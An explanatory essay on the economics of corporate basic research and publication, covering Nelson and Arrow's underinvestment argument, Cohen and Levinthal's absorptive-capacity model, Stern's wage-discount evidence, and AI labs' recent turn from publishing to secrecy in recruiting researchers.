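# Why companies do basic research and publish it, from drug firms to frontier AI labs

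## The puzzle of paying for research that rivals can read

Basic research is research aimed at understanding something, without a particular product in view. Universities and government institutes do most of it, but companies do more than people tend to suppose. *Back to Basics* (Akcigit, Hanley and Serrano-Velarde, 2013) puts the private share at almost 15 per cent in France and cites an estimate of around 22 per cent for the United States between 1993 and 1997. Many of these companies also publish their findings in journals and at conferences, where competitors can read them. Drug firms do this, AT&T did it for decades through Bell Laboratories, and frontier AI labs, the companies that train some of the most capable AI models, do it with part of their work.

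Economists have long found it puzzling that companies publish their research, because the company pays the whole cost of a finding that anyone can then use for free. In 1927, for example, the chemist Wallace Carothers began basic research on molecular structures at the chemical company Du Pont. The work led to nylon, which reached mass production in 1939 after five years and $27 million of applied research. Time's *$5 Billion Investment in Abundance* reports that European scientists also quickly built on Carothers's findings to develop other synthetic fibres. Although nylon made the project a success, Du Pont later had to buy the rights to manufacture Dacron, a product of the research it had funded, from European companies.

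A spillover is knowledge that one organisation produces and another uses without paying for it. Spillovers raise society's return from research without raising the return to the firm that did it, as the San Francisco Fed's *Reasons for Public Support of Research and Development* (1998) explains. Appropriability is the extent to which a firm can keep the value of the knowledge it paid for. Basic research tends to have large spillovers and low appropriability, and publishing the results would seem to make both problems worse for the firm.

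### Why economists expected firms to do too little

The standard argument comes from two economists who worked at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute. Richard Nelson published "The Simple Economics of Basic Scientific Research" in 1959, and Kenneth Arrow's paper followed in 1962.

Nelson argued that a successful basic research project often turns out to be useful in many fields, and nobody can predict which ones. A firm that makes one kind of product can therefore use only a small part of what it discovers, while a firm with many lines of business has a better chance of being able to use the result. Nelson's example was Du Pont, where Carothers began his research with no practical objective. The company made so many chemical products that it expected almost any breakthrough in chemistry to be worth something to it.

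Arrow (1962), in *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention*, made a more general argument based on three problems with research: risk, increasing returns in use and limited appropriability. Research is risky because nobody can predict its results from what goes into it. Insurance against failure would weaken the researcher's incentive to succeed. A large corporation can insure itself by running many small projects, though Arrow thought this an imperfect solution.

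Arrow used "increasing returns in use" to mean that information costs the same to discover whether one factory uses it or a thousand do. Once somebody has found a better way of making steel, each further use costs almost nothing, so the efficient price for the knowledge is zero. But at that price, nobody earns anything by finding it. If the discoverer charges for it, some steelmakers who could have used the method will go without.

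Companies also have trouble keeping the value of their research for themselves. Using information productively reveals at least part of it, and employees take it with them when they change jobs. Selling it is difficult too, because a buyer cannot judge its worth until he has it, and by then he has it for free. Rosenberg and Stern (2012) point out in *Why Was Rate and Direction So Important?* that without enforceable property rights, the buyer's willingness to pay then drops to zero.

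Patents solve only part of this. In Arrow's example, elaborate tests show that a metal resists high heat. A patent might let the discoverer charge everyone who builds with that metal. But a second inventor who reads the result and then tests chemically related metals is also using the information, and so is anyone who profits from what the second inventor finds. Arrow writes that a law that collected from all of them would have to be "unimaginably complex and subtle".

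The example shows why Arrow expected the shortfall to be worst for basic research. Its results are used in further research, which is the use that firms find hardest to charge for and whose value buyers find hardest to guess. A company that publishes its results gives up the ability to stop others from using them, which Arrow concluded was probably necessary for basic research to be profitable.

Some invented figures, in millions of dollars, make the argument concrete.

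| Project | Cost | Total value to all users | Share the firm keeps | Firm's profit or loss | Society's net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applied project | 10 | 18 | 70% (12.6) | +2.6 | +8 |
| Basic project, results published | 10 | 40 | 20% (8) | −2 | +30 |
| Same basic project, results secret | 10 | 15 | 80% (12) | +2 | +5 |

A project benefits society when its total value exceeds its cost, but it benefits the firm only when the part of that value the firm keeps exceeds the cost. The published basic project is worth by far the most to society, yet it is the only one of the three that loses the firm money. The firm would have to keep a quarter of the value (10 out of 40) to break even, and it keeps a fifth.

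In a later version of their paper, Akcigit, Hanley and Serrano-Velarde (2019) estimated the size of this gap from French data for 2000 to 2006, with 13,708 yearly observations of individual firms. The data supported Nelson's idea about breadth, because firms that worked in more industries spent a larger share of their research money on basic research, even among firms of similar size. The economists then used that pattern to fit a model of the whole economy, and calculated that firms do not take into account 68 per cent of the benefit that basic research in one industry brings to others. Their earlier version had put the figure at 89 per cent, so the exact number clearly depends on how one builds the model. They also found that firms in the model do too little basic research but too much applied research, whereas Arrow expected too little research of every kind.

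Firms can also overspend on research. The National Academies' *Economic Perspectives on Public Support for Research* describes companies that redesign a product mainly to take a rival's customers, crowd into a field where the prizes are large, or race to reach the patent office a week sooner. The report concludes that these habits do not overturn the general presumption of underinvestment, and in any case they concern research with a product in sight. More relevant here, the report points out that the theory is about quantity. Arrow and Nelson argued that firms would do less basic research than society would want, which is compatible with firms doing some. To explain why companies pay for the research they do, we need to find a benefit to the firm that the table leaves out.

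### Basic or applied, secret or published

The line between basic and applied research is less firm than it looks in the table. The United States National Science Foundation defines basic research as study "without specific applications in mind" and applied research as study to meet "a specific, recognized need". Nelson (1959), in *The Economics of Invention*, preferred to describe a spectrum from pure science to engineering, along which goals become more closely defined and surprises rarer. Many cases fall in between. Arno Penzias and Robert Wilson won a Nobel Prize for basic research in astrophysics at Bell Laboratories, but they were working on astrophysics there because it was relevant to microwave transmission and communication satellites. At the same laboratories, William Shockley's team built an amplifier that worked, though not in the way they had predicted, so Shockley returned to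 the theory of semiconductors.

In *Reflections on "The Simple Economics of Basic Scientific Research"*, Nelson (2006) admitted that when he wrote his original paper he had been partly captive to the idea that basic science has no interest in use. He had come to think that most modern research belongs to fields such as oncology or computer science, where people seek deep understanding because they have practical problems to solve. So the amount a company reports spending on "basic research" depends a good deal on who does the labelling.

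A firm that makes a discovery can apply for a patent, which lets it stop others from using an invention for a limited time, provided it publicly describes how the invention works. It can keep the discovery as a trade secret, but then it has little legal remedy if a competitor works it out by lawful means. Or it can publish a scientific paper, which makes the result available to everyone and gives the firm no right to stop anyone from using it. It can also file for a patent first and publish afterwards.

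In 1959 Nelson assumed that nobody could patent the results of basic research, but he later said he had been wrong about this. He described a patent on an antibody that picks out stem cells and is useful mainly for further research. The patent's claims also covered other antibodies that recognise the same target. Companies can therefore often patent a basic finding instead of giving it away, which makes it harder to explain why they publish.

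Doing research and publishing it are therefore two decisions, and a good explanation of the first may not explain the second. Suppose that by carrying out the basic project in the table, the firm's scientists also learn to make better use of other people's discoveries, which is worth another 3 million. The published project now earns 1 million instead of losing 2, but the secret version gains the same 3 million and earns 5. The firm has a reason to do the research, but it still earns 4 million more by keeping the results secret. Explaining why it publishes requires finding at least 4 million of benefit from publishing itself.

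The 3 million in this example stands for what economists call absorptive capacity, a firm's ability to recognise, understand and use knowledge produced outside it. A paper that is free to download may still take years of training to understand. The simple version of the underinvestment argument leaves this out, and so implies that a company might as well wait for others to produce knowledge. The National Academies concede that treating knowledge as free to use ignores the cost of preparing people to use it. Much of the later evidence is about whether a firm can buy that preparation by hiring or has to do its own research to get it.

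### What researchers can count

Nobody can observe directly how much a company learns from outside science, so the studies rely on traces.

The easiest evidence of a company's research to collect is the number of scientific papers with its name on them, but this count covers only what the company chose to publish. A laboratory that does excellent research and keeps it secret has the same count as one that does no research. When a company publishes fewer papers, the count alone cannot show whether it has cut its research or is keeping more of it secret. The count also gives minor and major papers equal weight.

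Papers that company scientists write jointly with outside researchers come closer to measuring contact, but they miss contact that produces no paper, such as consulting, conversations at conferences, or a phone call to a former supervisor. A joint paper also doesn't show who learned from whom. A university group may have supplied the ideas, or it may have supplied patients for a trial while the company did the thinking.

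A patent citation to science is a reference in a patent to a scientific paper, and researchers use it as a sign that knowledge from the paper reached the invention. The measure is useful because it ties science to something a company wanted to own. But lawyers and patent examiners add some of these references, so an inventor may never have read the cited paper. Inventors also use plenty of science they do not cite, and the measure misses whatever a firm keeps secret or sells without patenting, which matters a great deal in software.

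Even perfect counts of joint papers would not show whether outside contact improves a company's research. If companies with more joint papers also produce more valuable drugs, the contact may have helped. But rich, well-run companies may be able to afford both good drug research and scientists who collaborate with outsiders, in which case a weaker firm would gain nothing by copying the collaboration.

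Some of the studies address this with an instrumental variable, an outside influence that shifts the suspected cause but does not affect the result directly. For example, a town might want to know whether going to the gym makes people fitter. Comparing gym-goers with everyone else would be misleading, because people who are already fit are more likely to go. But if the town gives out free passes by lottery, chance alone decides who wins, so winners and losers start out equally fit on average. If the winners then go to the gym half a visit more per week than the losers, and after a year run five kilometres one minute faster, the extra half-visit produced that minute, and a full weekly visit would take about two minutes off the time.

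The lottery for free gym passes serves as the instrument. It must change how often people go to the gym, which is easy to check, and it must not affect their fitness in any other way. If each pass had come with a pair of running shoes, the shoes might explain the one-minute difference, and no amount of data on gym visits would reveal the mistake. The estimate also applies only to people who go more often because they won a pass. For companies, the equivalent is an event that changes how much a firm publishes, or how closely it works with universities, without otherwise affecting its inventions. Such events are scarce, and for each study that relies on one, it is worth asking whether the event could have affected the firm's inventions by another route.

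### Four explanations

Rosenberg (1990) put forward the access view in *Why do firms do basic research (with their own money)?*, arguing that a firm needs to do its own research to be able to learn from science done elsewhere. The talent view is that scientists want to make a name in their field, so a company that lets them publish can hire better people or hire them for less. The rivalry view is that a firm can use papers to keep competitors from patenting a finding or to draw a whole field towards its own way of working. The sceptical view is that the access a firm gains from doing its own research is no longer worth the cost. Arora, Belenzon and Patacconi offer evidence for this view from the behaviour of large firms, which appear to value the patents that come out of science but not the scientific capability behind them.

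## The access view: doing research to be admitted to outside science

In 1990, the Stanford economic historian Nathan Rosenberg published a paper in *Research Policy* asking why firms do basic research with their own money. The American federal government was then paying for about two-thirds of the country's basic research, its lowest share in some twenty years. No company could produce more than a small part of the science it might one day need. Rosenberg argued that a firm's own basic research is a "ticket of admission", because the best way to keep up with a research community may be to take part in it.

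### Why a free paper is still expensive

Anybody can read a published paper, but a firm benefits from it only when someone there notices it, judges whether it is right and works out how to use it. Suppose a university group reports that blocking a certain protein slows a disease. A drug company has to pick that paper out of the thousands that appear each month, decide whether the result will hold up, and judge whether its chemists could make a molecule that blocks the protein safely. Scientists who run experiments on similar proteins can do this fairly quickly, and a manager who only reads the journals cannot, because the scientists know which methods give false results and which details an author is likely to have left out.

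Cohen and Levinthal (1990), in *Absorptive Capacity*, drew on psychology to explain why. People learn new things by linking them to what they already know. Students who had first learned the programming language Pascal, for example, learned LISP much more effectively than students who started with LISP. A company also needs more than one well-read person. Many laboratories have a "gatekeeper" who follows outside work and explains it to colleagues, but the colleagues need enough background to understand the explanation.

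Cohen and Levinthal thought that hiring people who already have the knowledge could only partly substitute for doing research, because newcomers know the science but not the company's products, routines and problems. They cited a finding that new technical staff take considerable time to integrate, and a 1977 defence of Bell Laboratories by V. A. Vyssotsky, who worked there and wrote that researchers had to understand both the state of the art and the telephone system's difficulties. This is weak support, since a company might still find hiring cheaper than running a laboratory for decades, even with the delay.

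Doing basic research also helps a firm direct its applied work. A team that understands why a material cracks can skip most of the experiments that trial and error would require, and can better understand surprising results. Rosenberg wrote in a 1991 paper, quoted in Cafe Hayek's *Bonus Quotation of the Day* (2020), that the most successful American company laboratories had shown that fundamental research was possible in a commercial, "mission-oriented" setting.

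This explains why a firm might do basic research without caring much about the particular results. Cohen and Levinthal suggested that such research gives the firm general background knowledge, which lets it exploit new science quickly or become a "fast second" when a competitor makes a major advance.

### Long horizons, large firms and lucky finds

Rosenberg gave other reasons besides access. He treated basic research as a very long-term investment, so he expected it mainly from established firms that could wait for returns. He also expected it from some small companies, such as those in biotechnology, whose venture capitalists would accept a large risk for a large potential return. In addition, he thought firms could use basic research to demonstrate their competence to the government in markets where it is the only buyer.

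Nelson had expected basic research from firms with many product lines, because they can use more of whatever they discover. Cohen and Levinthal focused instead on what a firm needs to learn from others. They conjectured that as an industry comes to depend more on basic science, as the drug industry had, its firms will do more basic research, even if they make few products. The two ideas are compatible. Akcigit and colleagues found in French data that broader firms spend a larger share on basic research, which supports Nelson's idea but does not rule out that both broad and narrow firms also do it to learn from others.

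A firm with a good head start can lose less by publishing than the simple theory implies. If it has already used a discovery to establish itself in the market, rivals who learn of it later may gain little. Cohen and Levinthal's definition of a spillover even excludes knowledge that reaches rivals this late.

Companies also do some basic research by accident. Rosenberg gave examples of people who set out to solve an applied problem and stumbled on a basic finding, occasionally one that won a Nobel Prize. Penzias and Wilson at Bell Laboratories were trying to get rid of a persistent hiss in a sensitive radio antenna when they discovered that it was radiation left over from the early universe. AT&T had good reason to study noise in microwave equipment, but it could not have known that this would lead to a discovery about the origin of the universe, which it had no reason to study. Rosenberg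 therefore doubted that anyone could sort research into basic and applied by looking at the researcher's motives.

Accidents explain why basic findings come out of company laboratories, but the hope of one is a poor reason for a company to pay for basic research. An essay published by BBVA OpenMind makes this point about government subsidies, arguing that knowing science often brings unexpected benefits does not show how much to spend on it. A company that hoped only for luck might as well stick to applied research, which can also produce accidental discoveries, as when unexplained antenna noise led to the discovery of the cosmic microwave background. Access to outside science gives a company a reason to do basic research deliberately.

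### Putting absorptive capacity into a formula

A year before Rosenberg's article, Cohen and Levinthal (1989), in *Innovation and Learning*, had built a model of firms that spend on research and development (R&D) both to invent and to learn. At its centre is a formula for the knowledge a firm gains:

z = M + γ(θ·ΣM_rivals + T)

- z is the firm's total gain in useful scientific and technical knowledge.
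- M is the firm's own R&D.
- ΣM_rivals is the R&D of all its rivals added together.
- θ (theta) is the share of the rivals' research that spills over, from 0 if they keep everything secret to 1 if everything gets out.
- T is knowledge from outside the industry, for example from universities and government laboratories.
- γ (gamma) is the firm's absorptive capacity, the share of the available outside knowledge that it can use, again from 0 to 1.

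Suppose a firm does 10 units of research, its rivals do 40 between them, half of the rivals' research spills over, and universities and other outsiders supply another 30. The knowledge available from outside is then 0.5 × 40 + 30 = 50 units. If γ, the fraction of this the firm can use, is 0.1, it gains 5 units and has 15 in total. If γ is 0.6, it gains 30 and has 40 in total. The second total is more than two and a half times the first, even though the firm does the same amount of research and can read the same papers in both cases.

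The key assumption is that γ depends on M. A firm raises its absorptive capacity by doing research, and it needs more research to reach a given capacity when the subject is hard to learn. If an eleventh unit of research raises γ from 0.60 to 0.61, the firm gains that unit plus one per cent of the 50 units outside, or 1.5 units in all. If the outside pool were twice as large, the same unit of research would add 2 units. Other people's discoveries can therefore make a firm's own research more worthwhile, whereas in the models of Nelson and Arrow they mainly give it a reason to stop.

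The temptation to free-ride also shrinks. If absorbing outside knowledge took no effort, an extra unit of research by a rival would give this firm half a unit, compared with one unit from doing the research itself. With γ at 0.6, the rival's extra unit is worth only 0.3 to the firm, while a unit of the firm's own research is worth 1.5. Leahy and Neary (2007), in *Absorptive capacity, R&D spillovers, and public policy*, proved for a much wider class of models that when absorbing knowledge takes effort, a firm's own research becomes more valuable to it and its rivals' research less so. The gap between what society and the firm gain from an extra unit of research also narrows, but it remains. Aghion and Jaravel, in *Knowledge Spillovers, Innovation and Growth*, stress that even when spillovers lead firms to do more research, they may still do less than society would want.

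Whether spillovers raise a firm's research spending overall depends on its competitors. If θ rose from 0.5 to 1, the outside pool would grow from 50 to 70 and the eleventh unit of research would be worth 1.7, but more of the firm's own findings would leak. The firm gains more from the extra learning than it loses from the leak if its rivals' progress hardly affects its profits. If they compete for the same customers, it may lose more than it gains.

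Cohen and Levinthal tested the model on 1,719 business units in 318 American manufacturing firms. They combined data on R&D spending from 1975 to 1977 with a survey in which laboratory managers rated how relevant various sciences and outside sources were to progress in their industry. R&D spending as a share of sales rose more with the relevance of basic sciences, such as chemistry and physics, than with the relevance of applied ones, such as metallurgy. It also tended to rise more with the importance of knowledge from universities than with the importance of knowledge from equipment suppliers, whose advice is ready to use. In chemicals and electrical equipment, firms spent more where spillovers were greater, though this result narrowly missed significance with one of the statistical methods.

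These patterns fit the idea that firms do research to learn, but they also fit other explanations. Nobody had measured how hard each kind of knowledge was to absorb. Cohen and Levinthal assumed that basic science was harder because researchers do not aim it at a firm's particular needs. When computer science, which they had classed as applied, behaved more like a basic science, they attributed this to the field's rapid change. Industries that draw on basic science may also spend heavily because they have more promising things to invent. The spending data cover all R&D, so the results support the general idea that research helps firms learn, but do not show that basic research does.

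Leahy and Neary point out two weaknesses in the formula. First, γ depends only on how much research the firm does, regardless of how much there is to absorb. The formula therefore implies that a laboratory that can use 60 per cent of 50 units can use 60 per cent of 5,000 with the same staff. Second, the formula assumes that a firm's own research always adds more to its absorptive capacity as learning gets harder. But more research will not help if a rival's technology is so obscure that nobody outside can understand it.

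### Why access might require publishing

Under the formula, a firm that did its 10 units of research and kept the results secret would have the same γ as one that published everything. The access view can therefore explain why firms publish only if there is some outside knowledge that a firm cannot reach without publishing.

Much of what scientists know is never written down, such as which supplier's reagent is unreliable, which promising approach three groups have already abandoned, and how to hold the sample so that the measurement works. Economists call this tacit knowledge. Hicks (1995), in *Published papers, tacit competencies and corporate management of the public/private character of knowledge*, argued that companies publish largely because they need links with other research organisations. In this account, a paper signals that its authors have tacit knowledge beyond what they have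 written. Researchers barter this knowledge, and publishing also builds the technical reputation a company needs to trade with them.

Barter makes sense here because, as Arrow pointed out, a buyer cannot judge information until he has it. When a chemist calls another laboratory to ask why an experiment keeps failing, neither person can put a price on the answer. But the person called can judge whether the chemist is likely to have something useful to offer later, and a record of good papers is evidence of that. A company can publish such papers and still keep the know-how that makes the work easy to repeat, sharing it only with those it chooses.

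Partha Dasgupta and Paul David gave a broader account of this exchange in *Toward a New Economics of Science* (1994). University scientists earn their reputations by being first with a discovery, and they can establish that they were first only by disclosing it, so the reward for discovery also encourages openness. Between publications, they are rivals and have reasons to hold back. They may still share unpublished results with a circle of colleagues who expect to deal with one another for years, because anyone who takes without giving risks being left out. A company scientist whose employer forbids disclosure is a poor member of such a circle, however able she is.

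In the earlier example, suppose that 20 of the 30 units of knowledge from outside the industry are in print and 10 circulate only among people who contribute. A firm that keeps its research secret can then draw on a pool of only 40 units. With γ at 0.6 it absorbs 24, for a total of 34, while a firm that publishes still has a total of 40. Publishing therefore gains the firm 6 units, which it has to weigh against whatever its rivals gain from reading its papers.

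Besides papers, a firm can offer a university group money, equipment, data, rare compounds or jobs for its students in exchange, and it can answer questions privately without publishing the answers for competitors to see. Lim (2000) lists several ways firms build absorptive capacity, including their own R&D, ties to outside scientists and a working environment that suits scientists, and found that the mix varies by industry and scientific field. Hicks's argument is strongest where know-how matters a great deal and outsiders have no better way than papers to tell who has it, and weaker for a company that has something else academics badly want.

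### What would count against it

The access view makes one claim about research and another about publishing, and the second could be false even if the first is true. If doing research gives access to outside science, a company that closes its laboratory should become slower and less skilled at using that science, even if it keeps its journal subscriptions, recruits good graduates and sends people to conferences. If publishing matters as well, a company that publishes should learn more from outsiders than one that does equally good research but doesn't publish.

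If firms that only read papers, hire scientists or attend conferences used new findings as quickly and as well as firms that contribute research, that would be evidence against the access view. Evidence that secretive laboratories did just as well as open ones would weaken only the part of the view about publishing. Cockburn and Henderson's work on drug companies, which relates ties to university scientists to research productivity, and a study of which firms learn from computer science conferences come closest to making these comparisons.

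What a company publishes is also evidence of why it publishes. A company that wants access should publish most in the fields where it has most to learn, and its papers should be good enough to interest the people it wants to talk to. If it publishes mainly to please its staff, the topics should follow their interests. If it publishes to stop rivals from patenting, a dull but complete technical description is enough, in any outlet a patent examiner might consult.

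Timing complicates the test, because a firm that stops doing research still employs people who remember how, and it may go on absorbing outside work for years before anyone notices a difference. At a later stage, which Cohen and Levinthal called "lockout", a firm that has stopped investing in a fast-moving field no longer recognises the signs that the field has become valuable, and the longer it waits, the more it costs to catch up. When the chemical company Monsanto stopped making one type of silicon, for instance, the political economist Robert Reich worried that it might never be able to return. If lockout is real, managers' reports are poor evidence of whether it has happened, because managers may sincerely say they are missing nothing when they have lost the ability to tell.

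The access view has the most trouble explaining why American companies were already retreating from research when Rosenberg wrote. *A theory of the US innovation ecosystem* (Arora, Belenzon and Patacconi, 2018) reports that corporate patents have since come to cite fewer of the company's own papers and more papers from outside, so companies seem to be using outside science while relying less on their own. In Cohen and Levinthal's model, a firm needs less research of its own when outside knowledge is easier to absorb. Defenders of the access view can therefore reply that universities and start-ups now package their discoveries in forms that a large firm can license or buy. The reply is reasonable, but it needs independent evidence that learning has become easier. Without that evidence, they could explain any rise in company research by saying that science had become harder to follow, and any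 fall by saying that it had become easier.

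## The talent view: the right to publish as part of a scientist's pay

On the talent view, companies let scientists publish because the scientists want to, partly for the recognition and partly because papers help them find their next job. The companies would prefer to keep their results secret, but then good scientists would demand higher salaries or go elsewhere, so permission to publish becomes part of their pay.

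If the talent view is right, jobs that forbid publishing should pay more, much as night shifts pay more than day shifts. Economists call the extra pay a compensating differential. The access view doesn't predict this and may predict the opposite. If contact with outside science makes a firm's research more productive, its scientists may be able to bargain for a share of the gain, in which case open firms would pay more than secretive ones.

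### What biologists gave up in salary

The economist Scott Stern looked for this difference in *Do Scientists Pay to Be Scientists?* (2004). Comparing salaries at open and secretive firms could mislead, because the best scientists may both earn more and end up at open firms. Suppose a strong scientist gets three offers of $100,000 from firms that allow publishing and one of $120,000 from a firm that forbids it. A weaker scientist gets one offer of $60,000 with publishing and three of $72,000 without. Each would give up a sixth of the higher salary to publish. But the average open offer is $90,000 and the average secretive offer is $84,000, so anyone who pooled all eight would conclude that open firms pay more.

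Stern therefore compared the offers each person received before accepting a job. A biologist's talent is the same whichever firm makes the offer, so it cannot explain why one of her offers is lower than another.

Stern surveyed biologists who were finishing their first postdoctoral fellowship, the temporary research job that often follows a PhD, at leading universities and medical centres. His main sample contained 164 job offers to 66 people, according to *Scientific workforce*, a set of MIT lecture notes (Williams, 2015). For each offer, he recorded the baseline salary, whether the employer allowed publication, how strongly it rewarded publication, and whether the biologist could continue her postdoctoral research. He also combined the last three into a single index of how science-oriented the job was.

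When Stern pooled the offers, science-oriented jobs appeared to pay slightly more, but the difference was not statistically significant. When he compared offers made to the same person, those jobs paid significantly less. One estimate, which controlled for other features of the jobs, was −0.19 in log salary, a discount of about 17 per cent. Williams gives it as roughly 20 per cent.

The discount remained when Stern left out offers from universities, which differ from companies in many ways besides letting people publish. He also found that accepted and rejected offers were similar, which makes it less likely that open firms were making low offers to people they did not seriously expect to hire. Biologists with one offer had received much the same kind of offer as those with several.

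Still, the study covered only 66 people, all from elite institutions. Jobs that allowed publishing also tended to come with other freedoms, and Stern found that employers paid less when they offered excellent colleagues or a free choice of projects. Part of the 17 per cent may therefore be pay that scientists gave up to choose their own research. Williams also points out that the study doesn't show why the biologists valued publishing. They may have enjoyed taking part in science or wanted a public record to show their next employer.

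### Why a discount does not rule out access

Stern's model allows both views to be true at once. With the symbols changed to avoid a clash with the earlier formula, the wage is:

w = a·b + a·(φp − t)·S

- w is the scientist's wage, and a is her ability.
- b is what a unit of ability earns at a firm that keeps its research secret.
- S is 1 if the firm takes part in open science and 0 if it does not.
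- p is the extra value that a unit of ability produces when the firm takes part.
- φ (phi) is the share of that extra value that the scientist can bargain for, from 0 to 1.
- t is the amount of pay she would give up to take part, again for each unit of ability.

Suppose a scientist with an ability of 1 would earn $120,000 at a secretive firm. She values taking part in science at $32,000, and taking part makes her work worth $40,000 more to the firm. She can bargain for 30 per cent of that increase, or $12,000, so an open firm pays her 120,000 + 12,000 − 32,000 = $100,000. Before any fixed costs of running its research openly, the firm gains $60,000 from being open, of which $40,000 comes from her more valuable work and $20,000 from her lower pay.

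A wage discount like the one Stern found therefore shows that scientists value open science at more than the share of the productivity gain they receive. This is good evidence for one half of the talent view, that scientists will accept lower pay in order to publish. It does not settle the other half, because it does not show that the productivity gain is small or that the firm would have preferred secrecy.

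### Some scientists would stop publishing for nothing

An average discount can also hide large differences between people. Sauermann and Roach (2014), in *Not all scientists pay to be scientists*, surveyed more than 1,900 science and engineering PhD candidates soon to enter the job market about hypothetical industry jobs that did or did not allow publishing. The median candidate wanted 18 per cent more pay to give up publishing, while 24 per cent of candidates put no value on it, according to Harvard Business Review's *Scientists Require Higher Pay If They're Not Allowed to Publish* (2015). Some would not give it up for almost any salary. Among those most likely to go into industrial research, more than a third would give it up for no extra pay.

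People who cared about recognition from their peers or about contributing to society asked for more pay to give up publishing, while people who cared about money asked for less. Candidates from top institutions and those who rated their own ability highly also asked for more. These candidates expected higher salaries in any job, so a firm that lets them publish still has to pay them well, though less than if it barred them from publishing.

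The survey's 18 per cent is close to Stern's 17, but survey respondents gave up nothing by their answers, whereas Stern's employers had committed themselves to real salaries. The survey also measures what the median candidate wants, while salaries depend on how many employers want secrecy. If 33 out of 100 scientists don't care about publishing and only 30 jobs forbid it, employers can fill those jobs without paying extra. If 60 jobs forbid it, employers have to pay more to attract scientists who do care. Stern probably found a sizeable discount partly because he studied biologists from top institutions, the kind of people who put the highest price on publishing in the later survey.

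A secretive firm can therefore save money by recruiting people who don't care about publishing. But Sauermann and Roach, in *The Price of Silence*, an earlier version of the study based on 1,400 life scientists, warn that such a firm may end up with less able staff. They add that a company is unlikely to recruit top scientists without offering them the chance to publish.

They also consider how long the savings last. A scientist who accepts lower pay because she wants to advance knowledge may go on accepting it. One who is building a reputation may ask for a rise once she has it, or leave for a better job. The value of the arrangement therefore depends partly on whether publishing makes staff harder to keep.

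### Publication as a bargain

Gans, Murray and Stern (2017), in *Contracting over the disclosure of scientific knowledge*, treat publication as a negotiation between a firm and its scientist. The scientist wants to disclose her results, but disclosure may reduce the firm's lead over competitors. In their theoretical model, the two sides can agree on secrecy, a patent, a paper, or both a patent and a paper.

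In a simplified example with invented numbers, a scientist wants at least $150,000 a year to work in secret. She values publishing at $30,000 a year, so she will take any salary above $120,000 if she can publish. The firm will pay up to $150,000 for her secret work. If she publishes, that maximum falls by whatever the firm loses when competitors read her papers.

| Situation | Firm's loss from publication | Least she will accept if she can publish | Most the firm will pay if she publishes | Outcome |
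|---|---|---|---|---|
| Results of little use to rivals | $20,000 | $120,000 | $130,000 | She publishes |
| Results of great use to rivals | $50,000 | $120,000 | $100,000 | She works in secret for $150,000 |
| Same results, with a patent filed first | $25,000 | $120,000 | $125,000 | She publishes |

When the results are of little use to rivals, any salary between $120,000 and $130,000 leaves both the firm and the scientist better off than secrecy would. The exact figure depends on their bargaining power. When the results are more valuable to rivals, no salary makes publishing worthwhile for both. A patent can make it worthwhile again by reducing what the firm loses, so stronger patent protection may lead to more published papers.

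The discount may still be smaller than the profit a firm would lose by publishing an important discovery. In the example of the $10 million basic research project, the firm earned $4 million more by keeping its results secret. Even if it had spent all $10 million on salaries, a discount of 17 per cent would have saved it only $1.7 million. On these figures, a firm that published only to save on wages would publish minor results and keep major ones secret.

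The concession may be easiest to make in early research. Williams describes a 2008 model by Philippe Aghion, Mathias Dewatripont and Jeremy Stein, who started from Stern's discount and studied a related freedom, the scientist's control over what she works on. In their example, a drug worth $10 billion must pass through ten stages of research. If each stage has an even chance of success, the project is worth $5 billion on average, before wages, as it enters the last stage, and less than $10 million as it enters the first. Because scientists' pay is substantial relative to the project's value at the start but trivial near the end, it makes sense to save on wages by giving scientists freedom early and to direct them closely later. The economists used this to explain why early research belongs in universities, but a company with a basic research laboratory faces the same trade-off.

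On the talent view, the firm would rather its scientists didn't publish, whereas on the access view it wants them to, because publishing brings in outside knowledge. If that knowledge were worth $15,000 more to the firm than what it lost to rivals by publishing, the firm would pay up to $165,000 for a scientist who published, and would want papers even from one who found writing them a chore. *The Price of Silence* reports that some scientists do find it a chore. Sauermann and Roach (2011), in *Not All Scientists pay to be Scientists*, concluded that firms wanting to take part in open science may have to pay their staff to publish.

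Many firms reward publication. Economists use the term "pro-publication incentives" for company rules that reward or promote scientists for their standing among scientists outside the firm. These rules are hard to explain on the simplest talent view, since a firm that regards papers as a concession has no obvious reason to encourage more of them. They could still help firms recruit, because a promise to promote people for good papers attracts those who expect to write them.

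### Recruiting in AI

AI companies once made the bargain openly. Albergotti (2024), in *Tech companies go dark about AI advances. That's a problem for innovation*, recalls that for about a decade large technology firms drew academics away from universities with higher pay and a promise that they could keep publishing. After the release of ChatGPT, leading firms began asking employees to keep their work secret, and in some cases to stop publishing papers. On the talent view, this happened because the loss from publication grew larger than the saving on wages. The view also predicts that the newly secretive firms would have to pay researchers more or would struggle to attract them.

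OpenAI and Anthropic have grown rapidly while keeping much of their research secret. Nolan (2026), in *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent*, reports figures from Zeki Data, a British company that used public information to track 20,900 people in research and advanced engineering jobs at ten companies. Since 2022, the number of these staff has grown by about 97 per cent a year at OpenAI and 152 per cent at Anthropic, compared with 27 per cent at Google DeepMind. By early 2024, OpenAI was releasing very little about its most advanced work, and Anthropic was publishing its safety research but withholding findings about capabilities.

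The percentages exaggerate the contrast, because OpenAI and Anthropic started much smaller. A lab of 100 people that grows by 152 per cent adds 152 people, while a lab of 2,000 that grows by 27 per cent adds 540. The count also includes engineers, many of whom may never have expected to write papers.

Very high pay makes the growth even harder to interpret. Nolan describes salaries like those of professional athletes and shares that could make early employees billionaires. The talent view predicts that a firm that forbids publishing has to pay more, so a secretive lab that hires easily while paying a fortune is consistent with it. A researcher might want an extra $200,000 a year to give up publishing and still join a secretive lab because it offers her a million more than its open competitor. Owning shares may also make her want to publish less, since she loses money when a rival learns from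 her paper.

Scientists may also accept secrecy at a company to get access to computing power, since the right to publish is worth little to someone who cannot run the experiment. A policy manager at Stanford told Albergotti that researchers there often say they lack the computing power for their PhD theses. Roach and Sauermann (2010), in *A taste for science?*, found that PhD students who preferred industry cared more about salary and access to resources than those who wanted academic careers, and had a weaker "taste for science". The AI labs with the most money and computers are therefore well placed to attract the scientists who mind secrecy least.

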